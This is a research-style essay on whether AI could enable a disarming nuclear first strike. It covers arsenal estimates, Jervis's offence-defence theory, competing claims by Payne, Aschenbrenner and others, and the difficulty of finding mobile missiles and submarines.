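# Whether AI could make a disarming nuclear first strike possible, and whether rival powers could both accept the case for striking first

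## What is a disarming first strike, and what has prevented one?

A disarming first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate seriously. No state has attempted one. American and Soviet planners worried about one for much of the Cold War, and they built missile silos, long-range submarines and early-warning systems partly to prevent it. Some writers have revived the subject by arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) favours the attacker. They say AI could help a state destroy weapons that are safe today, or cut those weapons off from the people who would order their use, so that whoever struck first would win. How plausible this is depends largely on what keeps the weapons safe now.

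### First strikes, second strikes and the reasons for them

A first strike is the opening attack in a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to target the other side's weapons rather than its cities, an approach strategists call counterforce. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. It is not a policy, so it can exist without either government's approval, and both may be spending money to escape it.

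Whether a strike counts as disarming depends on how one reads "seriously" in the definition. In *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the average load of an American submarine missile at four or five warheads, and each submarine has room for 20 missiles. An attack that destroyed every American weapon except those on one fully loaded submarine would therefore leave about 80 to 100 warheads. Destroying 95 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 90. How much retaliation a leader would accept is a political judgement, but it is hard to think of a gain that would justify 90 nuclear explosions on one's own territory.

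An invented crisis helps separate four terms that people often confuse. Suppose two nuclear powers, Norland and Westmark, are close to war over a strait. Norland's air force proposes a disarming strike, which would hit Westmark's silos, submarines and airfields all at once. Norland's intelligence service instead proposes a decapitation strike, which would attack Westmark's leaders, command posts and communications so that nobody could order retaliation. A decapitation strike has fewer targets, but it would leave Westmark's missiles intact, and it fails if one surviving officer or an automatic system can launch them.

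Norland's president also has to decide when to act, if at all. If satellite pictures show Westmark's crews fitting warheads to missiles, she may conclude that an attack is hours away and strike first, which is called preemption. But the crews may be fitting warheads only because they fear Norland. Or Westmark may be doing nothing unusual, but expect to have a fleet of much quieter submarines in five years. Striking now because Norland will never again have so good a chance is called prevention. She could have either reason for striking either target.

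Russia, at least, takes decapitation seriously enough to write it into policy. Its published 2024 deterrence policy lists five conditions for possible nuclear use, and one is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that only three people hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. One of the other two must also sign the president's order. With so few people in the chain, Moscow has an obvious reason to put the threat on record. Kristensen and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match the 2024 text.

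Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a severe crisis. If Norland's best attack would still leave Westmark with three loaded submarines, Norland has little to gain from going first, Westmark knows this, and both can afford to wait. Take the submarines away and the position changes for both. Norland is tempted, and Westmark has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. (How far each side's fear feeds the other's is a matter for game theory.)

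Leaders can feel pressure to strike first even when they don't expect to destroy all of the enemy's weapons. A contributor to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* describes a Cold War scenario in which an American president uses a few nuclear weapons as a bargaining signal. The Soviets might mistake the signal for the start of a general war and feel enormous pressure to "use them or lose them". Knowing that, the president would have strong incentives to launch a massive strike first to limit the damage. Both sides would still expect retaliation, but they would also expect war anyway and prefer to be hit by fewer warheads. So a technology that reduced retaliation, without coming close to preventing it, could still make a crisis more dangerous.

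### Hardening, concealment and quick launch

A retaliatory force can survive an attack because it is too tough to destroy, because the attacker cannot find it, or because it has left before the attacking weapons arrive.

Hardening protects a missile by housing it in a silo, an underground launch tube of concrete and steel. A silo cannot move, and researchers outside government can identify silos and follow building work on them from commercial satellite images. A silo's safety depends on how close a warhead must land to destroy it and how many warheads the attacker must use. The United States has 400 silo-based missiles with one warhead each. An attacker that assigned two warheads to every silo would use 800 warheads to destroy 400. Russia's land-based missiles carry about 892 warheads, by SIPRI's estimate, so Russia would use most of them in such an attack and still face the American submarines.

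An attacker can destroy more warheads than it uses when each enemy missile carries many warheads that can hit separate targets, an arrangement known as MIRV. Russia has about 40 old SS-18 missiles in silos, each able to carry ten warheads, although it has probably loaded fewer to stay within treaty limits. If they were fully loaded, 80 attacking warheads, two for each silo, could destroy 400. Such missiles are both powerful first-strike weapons and very attractive targets, which is about the worst combination for crisis stability.

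Concealment protects submarines. A missile submarine is exposed in port, but once it is in deep water an attacker has to find it, and has to find all the others at roughly the same time. Mobile launchers, which are heavy trucks that carry a single missile, also depend on concealment because they have little armour. Satellites can see them in their garrisons, so they are protected only once they disperse along roads and into forests. Russia has given at least five of its road-mobile missile divisions a laser called Peresvet, officially to cover their manoeuvres, and Kristensen and colleagues think it may also be meant to blind spy satellites. Better sensing, with or without AI, would weaken this protection before either of the others.

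Launching quickly can protect weapons that an enemy can find. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A state with working sensors can detect the attack and fire its silo missiles before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch on warning. Russia keeps the missiles in its silos and on its submarines ready to fire within minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

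China also seems to be moving towards launching quickly on warning of an attack. Kristensen and Korda report a US Department of Defense assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, after which large ground radars can probably confirm it. Russia and the United States likewise want two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone authorises a launch. This check matters because nobody can recall a missile launched on a false alarm. Hardening silos and hiding submarines don't carry that risk, since a false alarm leaves both protections intact.

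Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground and their bases are easy to find, so they have to take off before the attack arrives. Their advantage is that a government can recall them after takeoff. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, and arming them could take hours or days, so a surprise attack would catch most of them on the ground. An attack after a week of rising tension might not.

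### The three arsenals in 2026

The table gives estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda. The split of Russian missiles between silos and trucks comes from adding up the entries in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a launcher table from the Federation of American Scientists. The split for Chinese missiles comes from adding up the figures for each missile type in the SIPRI survey.

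| | United States | Russia | China | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 | |
| Intercontinental missile launchers in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 | Hardening, quick launch |
| Mobile intercontinental missile launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 | Concealment |
| Submarine missile launchers (submarines) | 280 (14) | 208 (13) | 72 (6) | Concealment |
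| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 | Quick take-off |

Not every launcher is loaded. Two of the 14 American submarines are probably in long overhaul at any time, and one or two more in lesser maintenance. China has dug about 320 silos for its newer solid-fuelled missiles, but in December 2025 the Department of Defense said only that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. There is no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. The Chinese figures leave out 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26 missile, about a third of which have a nuclear role.

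All these numbers have become less certain. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had supplied no figures since September 2022. Nothing now obliges either side to limit its numbers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading stored warheads on to existing missiles and bombers. This could take months for submarines and years for land-based missiles.

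The three forces pose different problems for an attacker. About 970 of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American ballistic missiles are on submarines, so a disarming strike on the United States would depend mostly on finding submarines. A strike on Russia would require finding submarines and 198 missile-carrying trucks in a very large country, while destroying the silos before their crews could fire. In both cases, destroying one part of the force would achieve little by itself, because the rest could still destroy the attacker's cities.

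China looks like the easier target on paper, but the number of armed missiles an attacker would face depends much more on timing. China stores the vast majority of its warheads separately from their missiles. A surprise attack in peacetime would face perhaps 34 warheads on missiles, while an attack late in a crisis might face several hundred. The figure of 34 rests partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines may carry armed missiles on patrol, and Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to it. They interpret the new deployments and the early-warning system as an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability. In November 2025, China reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

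### Why "offence dominance" means something odd here

The claim that AI favours the attacker is part of an older debate about offence and defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave that debate much of its vocabulary in his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. In a land war, offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own.

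He split the idea into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mostly governs arms races. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, which governs what happens in a crisis. The answers can differ. A country might be able to restore its safety quite cheaply over ten years by buying submarines, yet still have to choose this week between striking first and risking the loss of its exposed missiles. The claim that AI favours the attacker could be about either question.

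Jervis argued that nuclear weapons produce results like those of a world in which defence is strong. They are usually thought to favour the attacker, because nobody can stop a large missile attack from destroying cities. But a victim with a secure retaliatory force will destroy the attacker in turn, so the attacker cannot profit. Security is also cheap, and he put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at under one per cent of national income. Both sides can be secure at the same time, and neither has to match every increase in the other's arsenal, because protecting a retaliatory force costs much less than threatening it. In a crisis, neither side gains by striking first.

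Nuclear strategy also reverses the usual labels for weapons. A missile that can only hit cities is defensive, because it is useful only for retaliation. A shield over one's own cities and a warhead accurate enough to destroy silos are both offensive, because either could free its owner from the fear of retaliation. Defending therefore means keeping the ability to retaliate, and offence dominance means that destroying or blocking a retaliatory force has become easier or cheaper than preserving it.

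Jervis liked submarines for this reason. Land-based missiles can attack other land-based missiles, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. Submarine missiles cannot sink submarines, so building more of them does not make the other side's submarines less safe. Jervis also thought submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit many military targets. That is no longer true, because the American Trident II missile, in service since 1990, is accurate enough to threaten silos.

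Jervis addressed one objection that still has force. If a nuclear war could proceed by small, controlled strikes, the side with more weapons might win by attrition even though both sides could still destroy each other's cities. Jervis answered that such a war would require both sides to believe in the rules, and that the United States could defeat the idea by patiently calling it mad. Stability therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, and Jervis accepted that ignorance could sometimes aid it. He wrote that the 1950s would have been more hazardous if decision makers had understood the danger of having vulnerable bombers and missiles, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

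His scheme also covers the world that the AI argument describes, in which both sides rely on submarines and techniques for hunting them become very effective. Offensive and defensive weapons would still be easy to tell apart, but offence would have the advantage. A peaceful state could in principle show its good faith by not hunting its rival's submarines. Jervis doubted that it would, because a government that knows it has no plans to attack finds it hard to see why its rival would feel threatened. He thought this world was unlikely to come about.

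## What does the offence-dominance hypothesis claim?

Those who think AI favours a first strike expect something close to the world that Jervis thought unlikely, in which submarines are easy to hunt. "Offence-dominance hypothesis" is a label for a family of such claims. No single text founded it, and most writers make only part of the argument. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. AI favours the attacker.
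2. The attacker's advantage extends to retaliatory nuclear forces.
3. A disarming first strike therefore becomes feasible.
4. The state that strikes wins.
5. So a state should strike first.

Each step needs its own support. Evidence that AI helps criminals break into banks' computers would support the first step but have little bearing on the second, because submarines are hard to attack for different reasons than computers are.

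The third step requires success against nearly the whole force at once. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker in peacetime must find a few submarines and hit everything else before the victim can fire. An attacker may have an advantage that falls well short of this. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera held that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and used "offense dominant" to mean only that offence is easier than usual. Suppose Westmark, one of the two invented powers, keeps six submarines at sea, and AI raises Norland's chance of destroying each from 10 to 80 per cent. That would transform naval warfare, but if the six chances are independent, Norland would still have only about a one-in-four chance of destroying them all.

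The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth either, because Norland might be able to win a nuclear war and still prefer peace. It would need a further reason to attack, whether preemptive or preventive.

### Three claims about who wins

The fourth step is ambiguous because people treat three different claims about who would win as one. The table shows them from Norland's point of view, assuming Norland has the better AI.

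| Claim | If Norland strikes first | If Westmark strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| A: whoever strikes first wins | Norland wins | Westmark wins |
| B: only the AI leader can win by striking first | Norland wins | Westmark does not win |
| C: our side wins whoever starts | Norland wins | Norland wins |

A Norland general could use any of the three claims to argue for a strike, because Norland wins in every row if it strikes first. The claims differ in the last column, which changes how much pressure each government is under.

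If claim A is true, timing matters more than the quality of anyone's AI. Both governments have a reason to strike first, and each knows that the other does too. If claim B is true, Westmark cannot win by attacking, but fear might still lead it to disperse its missiles, prepare to launch on warning, or try to wreck Norland's AI programme before the lead grows. Norland has a reason to hurry only if it expects to lose its lead. If claim C is true, Norland gains little by striking first and can accept letting Westmark do so. A government that believed C might be reckless about provoking disputes, but it would not need to fire early.

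### Payne's case for the attacker

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, made a general argument for the first step in *Artificial Intelligence* (Payne, 2018), an article in the journal *Survival* that compares AI with nuclear weapons as a military revolution. He thinks nuclear weapons heavily favour defence as long as they can survive a first strike. He argues that AI should favour offence because it is fast and precise and its analysis is free of human bias.

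Payne accepts that defenders can use the same qualities, but he gives two reasons why attackers would gain more. The first is that the attacker has the initiative by definition, and with mature AI that alone might be enough to overwhelm the defence. The second is that machines lack people's attachment to what they already hold. People value what they have more than what they might acquire, and they gamble more when losing than when winning. Payne thinks this helps to explain why the Prussian theorist Clausewitz considered defence so strong.

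The point about initiative is plausible for a fight between drone swarms, which might be over before the slower side had reacted. It is much weaker for nuclear forces. Better software doesn't shorten an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, and a defender with faster analysis could use more of that time to decide. A submarine that the attacker hasn't found can retaliate a week later, so it doesn't need to react quickly. Initiative greatly helps an attacker that already knows where the submarines are, but it does little to find them. Payne suggests they could be found by swarms of underwater robots, placed at bottlenecks in the ocean, that sense tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. He offers this as an illustration and does not estimate how well it would work.

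The psychological reason has a different problem. If both sides handed the fighting to machines, the defender would lose its extra resolve but the attacker would gain none, which gets the two sides to parity and no further. Besides, human leaders would still decide whether to start a nuclear war, and Payne himself expects the first military AI systems to be tactical specialists. Leaders' dislike of losses is not always a force for peace, either. If people gamble more when they are losing, a president who thinks his deterrent is slipping away may be readier to risk a strike than a machine would be. (How AI advisers behave in a crisis is a separate matter, which Payne took up in simulations in 2026.)

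Payne applies his claim to nuclear weapons in one sentence, writing that AI improves the chances of a successful first strike against states with limited arsenals and "could even shift the balance" against states with larger ones. He presents the effect on larger arsenals only as a possibility and doesn't work through how it would happen. He also doesn't claim that striking first guarantees victory.

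He writes about attacking early mostly to warn of it. He expects AI to revive a fear from the early nuclear age, that states will launch preventive strikes because they dread what a rival might do with the technology. In his most dangerous scenario, one power comes close to dominance and its rivals take great risks to stop it. He thinks a nuclear deterrent would ease the danger unless the leading power's AI made retaliation impossible. He calls the calculus against an opponent that also has AI "unclear", and he sees an evident danger in automating escalation.

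Payne's article could also support two incompatible claims. His argument about initiative leads towards claim A. But he also expects the best algorithm to defeat the rest comprehensively, even if it is only slightly better, whereas a nuclear arsenal as rough as North Korea's can deter a superpower. This expectation is closer to claim B or C, because a state with the second-best algorithm would gain little by moving first. Payne adds that nobody can be sure before a war whose AI is best, which leaves plenty of room for miscalculation.

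### Doubt may be enough

For the second step, Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops held in 2017 by their employer, the American research organisation RAND, where specialists in nuclear security and AI tried to look ahead to 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on networks that learn to generate convincing fakes, disagreed. It argued that most machine-learning systems can be deceived, so states would learn to hide their launchers by fooling the software.

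Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the task too hard even for advanced AI, because the attacker would lack data and struggle to tell real launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" thought AI would put existing forces at risk, or at least frighten their owners. "Subversionists" cared most about tricking AI. A state regains confidence in its missiles if it can fool the software used to find them, but it may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can fool its rival's warning system. The great improvement in AI since 2017 doesn't settle the disagreement, since states can use better AI to hide missiles as well as to find them.

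RAND's work on mobile missiles shows that an attacker can find a launcher and still fail to destroy it, because the truck can drive on while the attacker's missile is in the air. Geist and Lohn report that, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher would take three of the larger warheads on an American Trident II missile or five of the smaller ones. At that rate, an attack on all 198 of Russia's mobile intercontinental launchers, once dispersed, would take about 600 to 990 warheads. The higher figure is more than the American submarine force carries, and the United States would still have to deal with Russia's silos and submarines.

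Weapons fired from much closer would need only one or two warheads for each launcher. At very short range even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use those is easier to believe. But the attacker would have to base such weapons near its rival's territory, which would cause alarm, and the attacker might have only minutes in which to strike. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep these weapons at a distance.

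Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the third step being true. In an extreme case, they write, AI could make nuclear war winnable, but much less than that would upset the balance. A tracking system only has to look capable for a rival to fear it, and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, Geist says new capabilities might make people think "they're going to lose if they hesitate". Geist is describing people who believe claim A, without saying that they would be right.

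Geist and Lohn also give a reason to doubt the fifth step. A state with a credible ability to disarm its rival may not need to use it, because a frightened rival may back down as soon as a crisis begins. That makes the capability attractive even to a government that does not intend to attack, but its rivals cannot be sure of that. All this rests on expert discussion, though, and the participants who agreed that AI could weaken stability disagreed about how.

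### What a large lead could do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a bolder claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could let an attacker win through faster research, rather than through the faster action in battle that Payne describes. Billions of automated scientists could, in his view, compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition had technology 20 or 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours.

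He thinks this advantage would probably extend to disabling a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of tiny drones would slip across the border and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. He thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be enough.

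The Gulf War is a poor guide here because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition won despite missing a few Iraqi tanks, but an attacker that misses a few nuclear-armed submarines may lose its cities. Aschenbrenner also points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped 99 per cent. If Russia launched all its deployed warheads, about 18 would get through at that rate. He expects superintelligence to do far better, but the case then depends on inventions that nobody has made.

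Aschenbrenner's argument is a version of claim B, since it depends on a lead. Parts of it go further, towards C. A state with the "impenetrable missile defense" he mentions would be safe even if its rival struck first, so it would have no need to hurry. He concludes that the United States must keep a healthy lead and use it to enforce safety rules, and he fears a close race, in which new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence.

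Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, reply directly to Aschenbrenner. They follow OpenAI in describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks. They accept that he could be right about deterrence but see several reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons are simple, and the first ones contained no computers. American weapons are not networked, they write, so nobody can hack them directly. The arsenal is split between silos, bombers and submarines, and however good AI becomes at listening for submarines, physics limits how far useful sound can travel through churning seawater.

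Simplicity protects a warhead from hackers, but it doesn't help if the enemy has located the submarine carrying the warhead. Goldstein and Salib also concede that an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. The limit on sound matters more, though they don't quantify it and sound is not the only possible signal.

Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive on how a threatened state would respond. It could let more people authorise a launch, so that killing the president would achieve little. It could build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, which would risk ruining the global climate and which no missile defence could stop. They call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

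How quickly a threatened state could respond is in dispute. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* supports claim B by arguing that states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. That would be a serious problem if the countermeasure were a new class of submarine, but less so if it were a change in who may order a launch, which a frightened government could make in days. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research institute IAPS, raises a separate objection that would apply even if countermeasures came too late: sabotage by miniature drones would probably miss some weapons and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

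Goldstein and Salib do see one reason for an AI leader to attack early. If its advantage is temporary, it may want to conquer its rivals before they develop AGI. This motive is prevention, and it makes claim B most dangerous when the lead is large but shrinking. But they also argue that a leader could gain a good deal while deterrence held, by winning proxy wars where its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani stressed the limits of such gains in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They said that when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation, whatever other advantages the United States has.

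### Can anyone measure the balance?

The first step assumes that there is a balance between offence and defence for AI to tip. Critics have long complained that this balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), defended the idea by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Blagden, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), was still asking whether there is a meaningful balance that substantially affects how likely war is.

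The balance between offence and defence is harder to measure for a disarming strike, because the aim is to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces rather than take territory, and there are no past cases. A ratio of costs is also a poor guide when the result depends on whether even one submarine survives.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a more flexible definition. They write the expected success of an attack, S, as a function of what the attacker invests, A, and what the defender invests, D:

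E[S] = F(A, D)

This allows for partial and uncertain success. Following Glaser and Kaufmann, they also treat first-strike advantage (the second of Jervis's two questions) separately. So even good evidence for the first step would not establish claim A.

Their main finding is that the balance can change direction as both sides invest more. Take a computer system with N undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender both search for them at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is:

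E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side can find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each side can find five, the attacker can expect 2.5. At eight each the number falls to 1.6, and at ten it is zero, because the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for land invasions. Extra troops first help the attacker break through gaps in the line, and later help the defender close them. AI could let each side find more flaws or fly more drones, so it might favour attackers for some years and defenders after that.

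Missile attack is a likely exception. In the paper's example, a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each missile faces one interceptor that works nine times in ten, ten of 100 missiles get through, and 100 of 1,000. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were dense enough to block every missile. If the same holds for nuclear missiles, it helps deterrence, because the victim of a first strike would be the one attacking with its surviving missiles.

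Garfinkel and Dafoe do not model the search for hidden launchers, but their reasoning suggests that the roles would be reversed, because the attacker has to search every hiding place while the defender needs only one gap. If both sides keep investing, the number of launchers that escape could rise at first and then fall towards zero as the search covers nearly everywhere. An attacker would gain little from searching half the ocean compared with searching almost all of it.

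## Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker has to complete five tasks in order, and the weapon survives if any of them fails. Norland must detect something that might be one of Westmark's launchers or submarines, identify it, keep track of it, pass its position to a crew with a weapon ready, and hit it before it has moved too far.

| Task | How AI could help | What else limits the attacker |
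|---|---|---|
| Detect | Combining faint signals from many sensors | Range and number of sensors |
| Identify | Telling a launcher from an ordinary truck, or a submarine from a trawler | Detail in the recording |
| Track | Steering drones, predicting likely routes | Fuel, batteries, gaps between satellite passes |
| Pass on the position | Sorting reports, preparing target data | Slow communication under water |
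| Strike | Choosing new aim points faster | Flight time of the weapon |

Better software would probably help most with identification. Suppose Westmark has 10,000 large trucks on its roads and 20 of them carry missiles. A program that recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers would flag 19 launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks. If a better program mistook only a tenth as many ordinary trucks for launchers, Norland would have about ten to rule out and could send a drone to inspect each one. But inspecting the flagged trucks would not find the one launcher the program had missed.

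Press (2023) writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that AI is already helping to sort raw intelligence and to pick concealed and moving targets out of background noise.

### How far a launcher can drive

A truck carrying a mobile missile can keep driving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Geist and Lohn described this problem, and it is also Horowitz's main objection, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), to the idea that AI will expose mobile missiles. He adds that the truck also has time to move before the attacker fires, because the attacker must first send the launchers' positions to its forces.

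The area in which a launcher could be grows quickly. If it travels at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, and can go in any direction, the area is:

A = π(vt)²

At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could travel up to 13.3 kilometres during a 20-minute delay, which would put it somewhere within about 560 square kilometres, roughly the size of the Isle of Man. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so it would be only 140 square kilometres after ten minutes but more than 2,200 after 40.

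Real launchers cannot move this freely. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that the Soviet SS-25 missile system weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads and areas could support it. On a single road without junctions, the launcher in the example would be somewhere along 27 kilometres of tarmac, which is much easier to target than an island. Each junction would make targeting harder by adding possible routes.

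The delay also determines how many warheads the attacker needs. Geist and Lohn's figure of three to five warheads per launcher is based on a flight time of ten minutes. If the number rises in proportion to the area the launcher could have reached, a 20-minute delay would require 12 to 20. Attacking Russia's 198 mobile launchers would then take at least about 2,400 warheads, more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed.

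Computers can shorten part of the delay. Long and Green cite a 1988 American analysis which found that better procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The Air Force fielded improvements in the 1990s and again by 2006. But even if retargeting took no time, the missiles would still take half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia.

An attacker could get round this by correcting the weapon's course in flight, so that only the time since the last correction mattered. Conventional weapons routinely do this. Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally avoid relying on outside signals because an enemy might jam or manipulate the signals, and because hackers could get in through the receiver. A government that wanted to correct its nuclear weapons in flight would have to accept those risks. An armed drone already circling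 above the launcher would avoid the problem, but the attacker would need one above every launcher without the defender noticing.

### The hunt on land

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press make the best-known argument that hiding no longer works. They begin with silos, estimating that one American land-based warhead had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a very hard silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For the best submarine warhead, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent. As silos become easier to destroy, a state that doesn't want to rely on launching quickly has to rely more on concealment.

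They think concealment is also getting harder, because several changes reinforce one another. Drones and sensors left on the ground now supplement satellites and piloted aircraft. These systems collect more kinds of signal, in finer detail, and many can watch a place continuously instead of taking an occasional photograph. The results also arrive faster. Early spy satellites dropped their film in a canister for an aircraft to catch, and an analyst might wait weeks for a picture that would now arrive almost at once.

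Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of them American and allied sensors could observe. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and newer processing lets them detect moving vehicles. On a suitable pass, one satellite could view an average of 90 per cent of the roads, and it makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military and intelligence satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

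A launcher crew could use those 24 minutes to drive to the next shelter, provided that it knew the satellites' orbits and nothing went wrong. Lieber and Press therefore added drones:

| Sensors | Share of North Korean roads within view |
|---|---|
| Four drones circling 80 km outside the country | 54% |
| Four stealthy drones inside it, each able to move for five minutes to inspect a suspect vehicle | 84% |
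| Both together | 97% |

These figures are impressive, but they measure roads, not launchers. A launcher may be hidden in a tunnel, and one in view may look like any other large truck. The stealthy drones also need another sensor to show where to look, and they have to survive over enemy territory. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, warned that readers could get a somewhat exaggerated idea of how vulnerable launchers are.

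Size also matters. Russia is about 140 times as large as North Korea, and China about 80 times. Drones circling offshore can watch half of North Korea because nowhere in it is very far from the coast or the border, but they would see only the edge of Siberia. Russia and China also have much better air defences and can attack satellites. The calculation is good evidence of a threat to a small, poor nuclear state, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could disarm a large one. Lieber and Press accept much of this. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they write that the most powerful countries should be able to keep survivable forces while weaker ones struggle.

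The United States has previously sought to target mobile missiles in a large country. The Soviet Union deployed the mobile SS-25 in 1985, and in July of that year a US presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack such missiles. Long and Green quote a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, that gives the requirement as destroying at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Meeting that requirement against Russia's present 198 launchers would leave between 50 and 99. This would reduce the damage from a war that was happening anyway, but it would not be a disarming strike.

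American agencies relied heavily on intercepted radio signals to find mobile missiles. A launcher travels in a convoy with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and the crews may radio one another or report to headquarters. Satellites alone could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. The content of the messages could reveal a launcher's position more precisely, if analysts had listened for long enough to learn which launch site each reported location referred to. The Pentagon also began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

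Nobody outside government knows how well this worked. The NSA history devotes two pages to the agency's contribution, and the censors blacked out both. Long and Green infer some success from hints elsewhere, including Western press reports that intercepted radio signals revealed the Soviet Union's rail-mobile missiles. Their inference seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many launchers the United States could have found on a given day. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

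Sceptics tend to cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without confirming that they had destroyed a single launcher. Long and Green think the example is misleading. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, the Iraqis sent orders by landline and courier so there was little to intercept, and a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. Since then the United States has acquired stealthy drones, ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, and a system, first used in Iraq, that combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a transmitter quickly.

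Long and Green are probably right that years of preparation make a large difference. Their point about couriers is less convincing, because a nuclear state could use them too. They reply that couriers are slow, that crews would have to meet them at agreed places, and that governments dislike giving crews advance permission to fire. This is all true, but a government that thought it was about to lose its missiles because of its radio use might accept a lot of inconvenience.

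### Listening for submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by sound, because it travels far better through seawater than light or radio waves do. Passive sonar picks up the noise of engines, pumps and propellers. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine, but the pulse has to travel there and back, and it reveals the searcher's position to everybody nearby.

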